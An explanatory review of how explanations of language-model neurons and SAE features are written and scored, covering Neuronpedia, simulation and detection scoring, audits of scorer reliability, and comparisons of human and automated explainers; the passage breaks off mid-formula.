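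The high scores may have influenced players too. One apologised on Neuronpedia for submitting so many answers for the same neuron. GPT's explanation missed something important but had the top score, so the player was trying different wordings to beat it. Another replaced an answer with a slightly worse one because the site hadn't shown the first as beating GPT.

### Neurons with several meanings

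If a neuron has no single meaning, even a careful writer can't explain it both briefly and accurately. One player on Neuronpedia asked what "shalt thou" and "comes" could have in common, and suspected that the neuron needed two explanations. A broad summary such as "verbs and old-fashioned language" would cover both, but it would also cover thousands of words that don't activate the neuron. The writer could instead list the meanings and join them with "or". But a long enough list will fit any set of examples, even a random one, so a good fit is little evidence that the list predicts what the neuron will do on new text.

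Nanda's "polysemantic mess" button, or the warning on such neurons that Lin also considered, would have kept some bad guesses out of the catalogue. But a neuron with two clear meanings would have received the same mark as one with no pattern.

Researchers have since tried to separate a neuron's meanings before anyone writes an explanation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that selects texts at a range of high activation levels, not just the highest. It converts each text into a vector that represents its meaning, sorts the vectors into groups, and labels each group. The researcher chooses the number of groups in advance, so a neuron with one meaning would still get several labels, presumably similar ones, and a neuron with more meanings than groups would get at least one group that mixes meanings.

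*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) is stricter about lists. It uses a language model to select features with a single meaning and a good explanation. Under its instructions, the model may accept a comma-separated list only if the items describe one property. It must not reward explanations that give only the topic of the whole sentence, and it must be wary of vague words such as "things" and "terms". This is a reasonable way to collect good examples, but it excludes polysemantic features instead of explaining them.

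### Is ordinary language precise enough?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, argued that explanations can mislead partly because ordinary language is ambiguous. They found the phrase "related to" in over 90,000 of the explanations GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's catalogue, more than 30% of the total. One explanation was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

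Explanations of the form "X, specifically Y" have a similar problem. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods." This could mean that the neuron activates only on periods, or that it activates on all sentence-ending punctuation and periods are the main example. Two people could therefore test the explanation on the same question mark and reach opposite verdicts.

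Huang and colleagues accept that vagueness is useful in conversation, because it lets people say a great deal with few words and a listener who is unsure can ask. But nobody could ask GPT-4 to clarify a particular explanation. This part of the argument is weaker for a wiki written by people, because readers can leave a comment, as the player who corrected "measurements" did, and the author may answer. However, language models have written nearly all of Neuronpedia's explanations, and volunteers leave the project.

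A clearly worded explanation can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested a neuron explained as "days of the week" and found that it activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and that it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Clear wording does make such errors easy to find. If the explanation had been "words related to days of the week", someone could have argued that Philadelphia was somehow related.

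In May 2025, Neuronpedia changed its version of OpenAI's prompt to ask the explainer for more concise answers that omit wording like "phrases related to...". The page for the new prompt, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, lists recent explanations by Gemini 2.0 Flash such as "Legal citations", "Although" and "network". The page for the older prompt, *oai_token-act-pair*, has one by GPT-4-turbo that begins "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises", in which the first five words are unnecessary.

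A short explanation can be as vague as a long one. Two of the 20 recent explanations under the new prompt consist of the single word "code", which could mean any token in a program or only certain symbols. The example text next to one of them is about a scientific discovery in Southeast Asia. Another five, including "unclear" and "gibberish/randomness", indicate that Gemini found no clear pattern. These are close to what Nanda's button would have recorded, and more useful than an invented theme.

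### Patterns and programs instead of sentences

Huang and colleagues considered restricting explainers to a more precise subset of English. Readers would then need training to interpret it correctly, so they suggested that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better.

Boggust and colleagues designed a compromise, which they call semantic regexes, after looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia. It has three basic components:

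- a symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color";
- a lexeme matches the forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring";
- a field matches a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Writers can put components in sequence, offer alternatives, make a component optional, or limit the pattern to a context. For example, a pattern that matches colours only in political texts would include "Green Party" but not "green apple". The explanation for the invented neuron from earlier would be roughly `[:symbol for:][:field quantity:][:field unit of time:]`.

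In automatic tests on SAE features, semantic regexes written by GPT-4o-mini were about as accurate as its prose and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, against 139 and 55 for two prose methods. Boggust and colleagues then had the model describe the same features repeatedly from different samples of examples. It produced identical semantic regexes 33.6% of the time, but identical prose 12.2% of the time with one method and never with the other. On a public site, this consistency would make duplicates easier to detect and reduce vote splitting.

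The loss of readability was smaller than Huang and colleagues had feared, at least for experts. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts from their own institution descriptions of 12 features, some in prose and some as semantic regexes. For each description, the participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers measured how much more strongly the best of the three phrases activated the feature than the near miss did. Semantic regexes did at least as well as prose for 9 of the 12 features. One feature responded to times followed by "p.m.", and everyone who saw the regex included "p.m." in their phrases. A participant who saw the prose description left it out, thinking the feature responded to any time in the evening.

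Prose descriptions were clearly better than regexes for two features. One responded to days of the week in full sentences, but the regex led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The researchers had chosen features with accurate descriptions in both formats, so the study tested how well people understood a good description, not how easily they could write one. AI experts have probably used ordinary regexes before, whereas many of the players Lin hoped to attract would not have.

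Semantic regexes do not remove all vagueness, because fields still depend on ordinary words. One feature activated on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its description, `[:field musician:]`, could reasonably lead a reader to expect it to activate on the word "guitarist" too. Semantic regexes don't solve polysemanticity either. For features with many meanings, the model produced long chains of alternatives, which are equivalent to "or" explanations written in a different notation.

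Full programs are more exact still. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) reports programs that imitate attention heads, the components of a layer's attention part. The researchers replaced heads with these programs to test whether the model still behaved the same way. The programs accurately approximated a substantial fraction of heads in four models, and replacing those heads did not change the models' behaviour much. An English sentence can't be tested this way. But the result is about attention heads, and neurons may not be as easy to imitate.

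A catalogue can use more than one format. Boggust and colleagues asked their explainer for a short prose explanation followed by a semantic regex, mainly because this helped it get the syntax right. Neuronpedia could show both, so that casual visitors could read the prose and anyone who wanted to test the explanation could use the regex.

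## How is an explanation scored against the neuron?

An explanation, whether in prose or as a pattern, predicts which tokens a neuron will activate on. Researchers can score it by comparing this prediction with the neuron's real activations. Choosing the texts to test it on is the hard part, because most neurons activate rarely and a small sample may not contain the cases that would prove the explanation wrong.

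### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring in 2023, and Neuronpedia's game used their tool. It has four steps:

1. The subject model processes a set of passages, and the software records the neuron's activation at every token.
2. The simulator, another language model, receives the passages and the explanation, but not the activations.
3. The simulator predicts an activation for each token, going only by the explanation.
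4. The software calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, pooling the tokens from all the passages.

The formula is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here *a* is the real activation at a token, *p* is the predicted one, *ā* and *p̄* are their averages, and Σ means the sum over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a simulator that predicted half the real activation at every token, such as 5 where it was 10, would still score 1.

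OpenAI usually scored the explanations in its catalogue on five passages with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones, as Huang and colleagues describe. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives two reasons for this "top-and-random" mix. First, a small random sample might contain hardly any activations to predict. Second, if a neuron is polysemantic, there may be no simple explanation that fits all its activations, but one could still fit the strongest.

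Most explanations scored poorly even on this favourable mix. The average score in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. OpenAI found explanations scoring at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of its catalogue. It considered most of those neurons not very interesting. OpenAI interpreted a score of 0.8 to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, which is a narrower claim than "this explanation is 80% right".

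### The cat with a colour before it

The table uses six invented tokens to show how the scorer could give a higher score to "the word 'cat'" than to "cat with a color before it", as Lin complained. The simulator predicts 10 where an explanation applies and 0 elsewhere.

| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "the word 'cat'" | Prediction from "'cat' after a colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" in "blue cat" | 9 | 10 | 10 |
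| "cat" in "white cat" | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| "cat" in "black cat" | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| "cat" in "the cat" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "cat" in "my cat" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.45** | **1.00** |

For "the word 'cat'", the numerator is 43.3 and the two sums of squares are 113.3 and 83.3, so the score is 43.3 / √(113.3 × 83.3), or about 0.45. On the same six tokens, the correct, more precise explanation scores 130 / √(113.3 × 150), which rounds to 1.00.

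Without "the cat" and "my cat", the two explanations make identical predictions for the four remaining tokens, and both score 0.99. This is likely to happen in practice, since the five top passages all mention cats with a colour and the five random ones probably mention no cats.

The vaguer explanation can win instead of tying if the simulator makes a mistake. Suppose the simulator overlooks the word "black" and predicts 0 for that cat. The precise explanation then drops to 0.53, while "the word 'cat'" stays at 0.99. A more detailed explanation gives the simulator more opportunities to make a mistake, and without any plain cats in the sample, the extra detail doesn't raise the score.

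### How often would five random passages expose the mistake?

Huang and colleagues give another example of this problem, in which a neuron activates only on "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The top passages all contain "2000", so the test can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random passages contains "2001".

Let *p* be the share of passages in the collection that contain "2001". One random passage lacks it with probability 1 − p, and all five lack it with probability (1 − p)^5. So the chance that at least one of them contains it is

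1 − (1 − p)^5

For small *p*, this is roughly 5p. If one passage in a hundred contains "2001", the sample includes such a passage 4.9% of the time. If one in a thousand does, the figure is 0.5%, and a researcher would need almost 700 random passages for an even chance of finding one.

Even then, the penalty could be small. Suppose the ten passages have 64 tokens each, the neuron activates equally strongly on one token in each of the top five, and the explanation is wrong about a single token in a random passage. The score would still be 0.91, well above OpenAI's threshold for a good explanation. The plain cats lowered the score in the table so much only because they were two of its six tokens.

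### An audit of the best explanations

The calculation proves that a bad explanation can get a high score. To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations in OpenAI's catalogue that scored at least 0.8, and tested each in two ways.

Precision was measured by asking GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, putting each in a sentence, and checking whether the neuron activated on it. Over 95% of these test sentences were valid when checked by hand. Recall was measured by searching a large text collection for tokens that activated the neuron, then asking GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the explanation. Regular expressions replaced GPT-3.5 for explanations about spelling, which the model handles badly.

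Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not activate on about a third of the examples that fit their explanations. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the examples that activated the neurons did not fit the explanations. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations therefore contained real information about their neurons, but far less than most readers would expect from a score of 0.8.

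Some errors are hard to excuse as borderline cases. According to its explanation, one neuron was supposed to activate on reflexive pronouns. It activated on "themselves" in "They blamed themselves for the failure", but not on "herself" in "She prepared herself for the interview", and it also activated in a sentence about twisting a doorknob. Another neuron was supposed to activate on years, but it activated on 1959 and not on 2003.

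Across the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so the difference between a score of 0.82 and one of 0.95 would not have helped a reader choose between two explanations. However, every explanation in the audit had scored at least 0.8, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range. We can't tell from this result whether explanations that score 0.8 are better than those that score 0.2.

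The audit was also strict in counting any activation above zero as active, since OpenAI claimed only that these explanations covered the strongest activations. Weak activations probably account for some of the missing recall. But someone reading an entry that just says "days of the week" can't tell that it applies only to the strongest activations.

### Detection and fuzzing

In 2024 EleutherAI proposed judging an explanation by how well it separates text that activates a feature from text that doesn't. An SAE feature is typically active in fewer than one context in 10,000, so a user usually needs to know whether it is active before asking how strongly. In EleutherAI's two main tests, detection and fuzzing, a language model therefore gives yes-or-no answers, which makes the tests at least five times cheaper than simulation.

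In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a few passages, then decides which passages activate the feature, without having to find the exact token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, EleutherAI's researchers used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. They drew ten activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Explanations based only on the strongest examples did worse on the weaker passages, which a test using only the top five passages could not have shown.

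Balanced accuracy is a common way to summarise the scorer's answers. It is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1.

In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens match the explanation. In one example, the feature is for positions in American football, so marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" in a sentence about offensive line coaches is wrong. The researchers create wrong examples by marking random tokens on which the feature is inactive.

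The two tests reveal different mistakes. Fuzzing would probably give "the word 'cat'" and "'cat' after a colour" the same high score, because either explanation is enough to distinguish a mark on "cat" from a mark on another word in the passage. Detection could separate them with a passage in which "cat" doesn't follow a colour, since only the first explanation would wrongly match it. EleutherAI's researchers therefore recommend using both tests.

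Detection still depends on a plain cat appearing in the sample. If one passage in a thousand contains a plain cat, 100 random passages have only a 9.5% chance of including such a passage. Even then, wrongly accepting one passage out of 100 would lower balanced accuracy by just 0.005. EleutherAI acknowledged that its tests, like simulation, favoured recall, and that random counterexamples were weak evidence of precision. Its researchers also inspected the fuzzing results by hand and found that the scorer was very poor at recognising wrongly marked passages.

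The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. EleutherAI considered this a useful check but did not treat simulation as the truth. Given Huang's audit, closer agreement would not necessarily have been a good sign.

EleutherAI's researchers also tried two methods that don't ask a model for a verdict. Surprisal scoring measures whether reading the explanation helps a language model predict the words of activating passages more than those of other passages. Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query and checks whether it retrieves the activating passages. Both agreed much less with human ratings than fuzzing did, but embedding scoring takes the least compute of all these methods, so the researchers suggested it mainly for filtering out obviously bad explanations.

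### Tests on generated and near-miss text

Researchers can test an explanation by having a language model write new passages from it and checking whether they activate the feature. This way, they don't have to wait for a random passage to contain the right counterexample. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is just "the word 'stop'", the model might write about a bus stop. The feature would not activate, which would show that the explanation was too broad.

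EleutherAI tested 300 explanations by having a model write ten example sentences from each. A significant share of the explanations produced no activating sentences. Some of these explanations may have left out essential context, but the model may also have failed to write sentences that fit them.

Generated text is much less useful for finding explanations that are too narrow. If the explanation is "'stop' after 'don't'", every generated sentence may activate the feature, and the explanation gets a perfect score even if the feature also activates on "won't stop", because no sentence tested that phrase.

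A method called SASC has the same blind spot. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, SASC compares a unit's average activation on text generated from an explanation with its average on unrelated text. Its developers tested it on artificial units whose meanings they had chosen, and it recovered the right explanation for 88% of them. Atkinson and Feucht suspect this figure overstates how well the method works, because the texts used to find the explanations came from the same dataset as the meanings.

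Near-miss text resembles what activates a feature but does not activate it. EleutherAI looked for such text among the passages that activate neighbouring features, which have similar directions. The neighbour of a feature for coloured cats might be a feature for cats in general, and passages that activate the general feature would include the plain cats that random sampling misses. But neighbouring features are often active on the same passage, in which case the passage isn't a counterexample. EleutherAI had not fully solved this problem and left the results out of its main comparison. Ma and colleagues later searched for near-miss sentences directly.

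*FADE* (2025) combines four measures because a single test, such as simulation, often gives an incomplete or misleading picture. The measures are clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Boggust and colleagues, who used all four to evaluate semantic regexes, explain how they work. Clarity measures whether text that a model writes from the description activates the feature more than random text does. For responsiveness and purity, a model rates how well existing passages match the description on a scale from 0 to 2, and the researchers discard those rated 1 as uncertain. Purity is high if the passages that activate the feature most also match the description. Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on the model's output, so measuring it requires an intervention.

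### Which measures can detect a bad explanation?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the scoring measures. It starts with a neuron that activates on pets and is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, so recall alone can't distinguish "animal" from "pet". Precision has a similar limit, since "dog" scores as well as "pet" when every picture of a dog activates the neuron.

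Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for any measure that scores explanations. Both start with the correct labels for a neuron, which record whether each input fits its explanation. The Missing Labels Test removes half of the positive labels at random, imitating an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds as many wrong positive labels as there were right ones, imitating an explanation that is too broad. A sensible measure should give a lower score in both cases. They counted a measure as passing if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both in real image and language models and in simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

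The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Measure | Half the correct labels removed | Wrong labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
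| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |

Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either).

Most of the failures occurred because neurons activate rarely. Suppose a neuron activates on 1,000 tokens out of a million, and its explanation covers those 1,000 and another 1,000 by mistake. Half of the tokens it covers are wrong, but it still correctly excludes 998,000 of the 999,000 inactive tokens. Balanced accuracy is therefore 0.9995, almost a perfect score. F1 is only 0.67, because it ignores the correctly excluded tokens.

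The result for correlation is particularly relevant to OpenAI's scores. The formula was sound, but it failed the Extra Labels Test when half of the inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations. Oversampling these makes correlation behave more like recall, and Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang's audit found low F1 scores among explanations that had scored so well. Asking people whether the top examples fit an explanation measures only recall, so it has the same weakness to a greater degree. *Beyond Top Activations* tries to make it affordable for human raters to judge a wider range of inputs.

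Tests on generated text have the opposite bias. Their labels are always incomplete, because a model asked for examples of "dog" will not supply the cats that also activate a neuron for pets. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on such tests alone.

They also tested how reliably each measure ranked right explanations above wrong ones, using neurons whose meaning was already known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores close to 0, correlation did best with 0.88, but it dropped to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

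Real explanations don't go wrong by random relabelling, but the results were essentially the same when the researchers used genuine broader categories instead of random extra labels. Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Uniform sampling is also inefficient, because a researcher may have to score thousands of tokens to find a few on which the neuron is active. OpenAI used the top passages to avoid this.

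### Scoring in 2025 and 2026

The older methods are still in use despite these criticisms. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the two systems that dominate current practice are OpenAI's simulation scoring and Delphi, the software that grew out of EleutherAI's work.

Some researchers use lighter checks. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the top-activating passages of 100 features, describes each feature and scores it against written rules. The researchers compared GPT-4o's judgements with human annotators'. But however well the two agree, a score based only on top passages cannot show that a description is too broad. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) calculates F1 on activating examples the explainer has not seen and on random negatives. F1 is one of the better measures, but a small set of random negatives will rarely include passages that resemble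 the activating ones, so a description that is too broad could still score close to 1.

Scores also have to be repeatable to be comparable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features from two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure each time. They then calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that the same explanations score well each time, and a value near 0 means that almost none of the variation comes from lasting differences. They regard anything below 0.5 as poor. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

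| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores stayed fairly stable under rewording that preserved the meaning, as they should. Fuzzing scores did not, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. But drawing different examples from the same text collection changed the simulation scores so much that the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict.

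Some of the variation between text collections may be legitimate, since a feature for legal terms will look different on a collection of computer code. But that can't explain the changes between draws, or between two general collections of web text. Averaging over features hides these changes. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four text collections, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. This may be acceptable to a researcher who wants only an average over many features, but it matters to a visitor to Neuronpedia, who sees a single score for the feature they are looking at.

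Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and reporting how stable the results are. They used one scorer model and 100 to 267 features per condition, so the exact figures could differ in other setups.

A scorer may also get the right answers without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia had cut the activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the key token was the ninth in 91.3% of them. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without looking at the explanation or the text, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring.

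Neuronpedia had not stored the marks' positions, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring code and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in non-activating passages were at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, no longer clearly better than the models. But a rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969, and that result doesn't depend on their positions. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in activating ones.

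OpenAI's simulation data has a similar weakness. For 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's predictions had an average score of 0.160. Chen replaced them with a rule that predicts the same activation for every token in the five top passages and zero for every token in the others. The rule scored 0.227, although it contains no information about which words activate the neuron. GPT-4 had not been told which passages were the top ones, but that information alone was enough to score higher than its token-by-token predictions.

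There is little sign that the models scoring Neuronpedia's features used the ninth-token shortcut. They rarely followed it when it gave the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such cases per model. Chen couldn't rule out that the number of marks influenced the models. In a separate simulation test with 49 features, a commercial model called Jev ranked the features fairly similarly on Neuronpedia's centred passages and on passages cut at random positions. However, its average score was much higher on the centred passages (0.478 against 0.331), so it is risky to compare scores from sites that cut their passages differently.

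Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions, marking activating and non-activating passages in the same way, and publishing each score next to the best score that a rule can get without the explanation. Another check is to give the scorer an explanation of a different feature. With these mismatched explanations, Jev's score on the randomly cut passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013. The score for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough for volunteers to run, fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

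## Do people write and judge explanations better than language models?

In 2023, OpenAI's contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but by October 2024 a specially trained model slightly outscored a human expert. The most careful measurements of how well people judge explanations come from image models, where human judges beat cheap software only when a project can pay for enough judgements to outweigh the judges' mistakes.

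### Contractors and players

Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write explanations to compare with GPT-4's. In its announcement of the results, OpenAI reported that average scores rose with the capability of the explainer, but that "even GPT‑4 gives worse explanations than humans". The announcement does not include the size of the difference.

In his 2025 retrospective, Lin wrote that half of the more than 10,000 explanations from Neuronpedia users had scored higher than GPT-4's. This is roughly what we would expect if users and GPT-4 were equally good at writing explanations, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because they worked under very different conditions.

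Players could choose which neurons to attempt. Someone who liked GPT-4's explanation could vote for it and move on, so players probably wrote new explanations mainly where they thought GPT-4 had done badly. This could raise their win rate even if they were no better than GPT-4. Suppose players are exactly as good as GPT-4, so that for any neuron both scores are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. If players attempted every neuron, they would win 50% of the time. If they attempted only those where GPT-4's score fell in the lower half of the range, they would win 75% of the time. With selection that strong, a win rate of 50% would mean that players were worse than GPT-4.

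Players also started with GPT-4's answer, so they could keep what was right and correct the rest, whereas GPT-4 had no earlier answer to improve on. They could also reword an answer until it beat GPT-4's score, which is closer to editing for a particular scoring tool than to explaining a neuron from scratch.

On the other hand, the scorer sometimes gave players lower scores for being precise, as with the coloured cats, and many players were presumably beginners. We don't know the net effect of these influences. The figure shows only that people who had seen GPT-4's explanation could often write one that scored higher.

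Players also selected the neurons on which they are compared with GPT-4, which may affect the comparison. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scores based on explanations make it hard to tell how good the explanation is from how interpretable the unit is. A low score may mean that the writer did badly or that the neuron has no short explanation. The best way to compare writers is therefore to give them the same randomly chosen neurons and the same passages, hide their answers from each other, and score their explanations on new text.

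### Two early wins for software

In some studies, automated explanations did at least as well as human ones. One study used SASC, the method that scores an explanation by generating text from it. Atkinson and Feucht describe how SASC's developers applied it to "transformer factors" in BERT, which are features from a forerunner of SAEs. SASC collected the short phrases that most activated each factor and had a language model summarise them. Its explanations scored higher than human ones, although scores fell in later layers.

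However, the score was SASC's own, which can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. If a factor responded to all sports and SASC produced "professional football", every sentence generated from that explanation might activate the factor strongly. A person who wrote "sport" could score lower, because some of the generated sentences might be about sports that activate the factor only weakly.

The other study tested MAIA, a system that uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to run experiments on units in image models. MAIA can look up the pictures that activate a unit most, generate new pictures, edit existing ones, and use the results to plan its next experiment. For example, if a unit seems to respond to dogs on grass, MAIA can replace the grass with sand and test whether the activation changes.

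MAIA's developers gave people the same instructions and tools as MAIA. They then built synthetic neurons with known meanings and asked human judges to compare the explanations. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of MILAN, an older automated method, but only marginally preferred them to the human ones. The known meanings made this test cleaner than most, but also easier than working on real neurons, which may not have a meaning that anyone can put into a phrase.

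### An expert against a trained explainer

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest thing to a controlled comparison on language model neurons. Transluce, the research lab where they work, released explanations for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Because these neurons are gated, Transluce explained each one's positive and negative activations separately.

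Their method relies on making many attempts and keeping the best. In one example, the neuron activates on fragments such as the "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". One of an explainer's five attempts identified the fragments and scored 0.86. Another suggested terms related to technical information or official documentation, and scored 0.01. A catalogue that kept one attempt chosen at random would probably have got this neuron wrong.

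To train a better explainer, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 explanations each for the positive and negative activations of 2,000 neurons. They used a simulator to pick the best explanation from each set, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 explanations for each case in the catalogue, and they again used the simulator to pick the best. Writing more explanations always helped, but the gains shrank quickly.

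Four human experts first explained several neurons each. The researchers chose the one who consistently scored higher, a member of their own team, to explain 100 random neurons. The expert worked from the same pool of passages as the explainer model and did not see its answers, but could check the simulation score and revise. Each neuron took about 3.6 minutes and three attempts. For both the expert and the model, the researchers selected the best attempt on one set of passages and evaluated it on another, so neither could score higher just by fitting the first set unusually well.

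| Simulator | Automated explanations | Human explanations | Neurons on which the automated one won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second simulator was needed as a check because the first had learned from machine-written explanations and might have been better at interpreting their style than a person's. The gap was smaller with the second simulator but still statistically significant (p = 0.02).

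Higher-scoring explanations do not always look better to a reader. For one neuron, the software wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" and gave "off-policy", "learning" and "confidence rate" as examples. The expert wrote that the neuron responds to terms related to reinforcement learning and listed efficiency, RL, policy, converge, training and a few others. The software's explanation scored 0.83 and the expert's scored 0.74, but most people would say they mean the same thing.

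The comparison's main weakness is that the software had 25 attempts and the expert had about three, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if both had the same number. The test also used 20 passages with very high activations and 5 random ones, a mix that does little to penalise explanations that are too broad. Choi and colleagues add that a fine-tuned simulator could learn to reward patterns that people can't interpret.

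For a large catalogue, though, being able to make 25 attempts is an advantage. The procedure cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, including scoring. At the expert's pace, a person would need about 27,500 hours, or almost 14 years of full-time work, to explain one sign of every neuron in this model. The expert was also the best of four, so an ordinary volunteer would probably have scored lower.

### How would newer models compare?

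The explainers in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't directly measure how people compare with models from 2025 or 2026. If the trend OpenAI saw in 2023 has continued, newer models should write better explanations. But Atkinson and Feucht say that explanations improve slowly as explainer size increases, and the limits of short explanations apply to any writer.

More capable models may not always write better explanations. Choi and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered the score of its best attempt, perhaps because its attempts became more alike. Explanations from a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters also scored slightly higher than those from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that had supplied its training examples. Training on good explanations and choosing among varied attempts both raised scores without using a larger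 model to write the explanations.

Human and automated scores in their study also tended to be high or low for the same neurons. This suggests that some neurons are hard to explain whoever writes the explanation, and that a better writer, human or model, may not help much with the neurons with the lowest scores.

### People as judges

OpenAI also used people to check its automatic scorer, because an explanation could help a language model predict activations without making sense to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Larger simulators did better than smaller ones, but by human evaluation they had not yet reached human performance.

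Many researchers have since asked crowds of paid raters to judge explanations directly. Usually each rater sees the inputs that activate a neuron most and says how well an explanation fits them. This measures only recall, however good the raters are, because they never see inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, the CVPR paper on rating explanations, a rater instead sees 15 pictures and a phrase such as "lizard", and selects the pictures that contain a lizard. The rater doesn't need to know anything about neurons. Software then calculates the correlation between these labels and the neuron's real activations. Because raters don't have to look for a theme, they can't invent one, as the annotators in the BERT study sometimes did.

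The obvious drawback of using human raters is the cost. *Beyond Top Activations* used 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. According to the paper's supplement, a task with 15 pictures took about 15 seconds and paid 5 cents, plus a 1-cent fee to Amazon, so each label cost 0.4 cents. Collecting three labels for every picture would cost $600 to test only one explanation of one neuron.

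### Choosing which pictures to show

A small random sample takes less work but, as with text, can easily miss the cases that matter. If 50 of the 50,000 pictures contain a lizard, a random sample of 180 has only a 16% chance of including at least one of them.

The correlation is the average, over all pictures, of the product

ā × c̄

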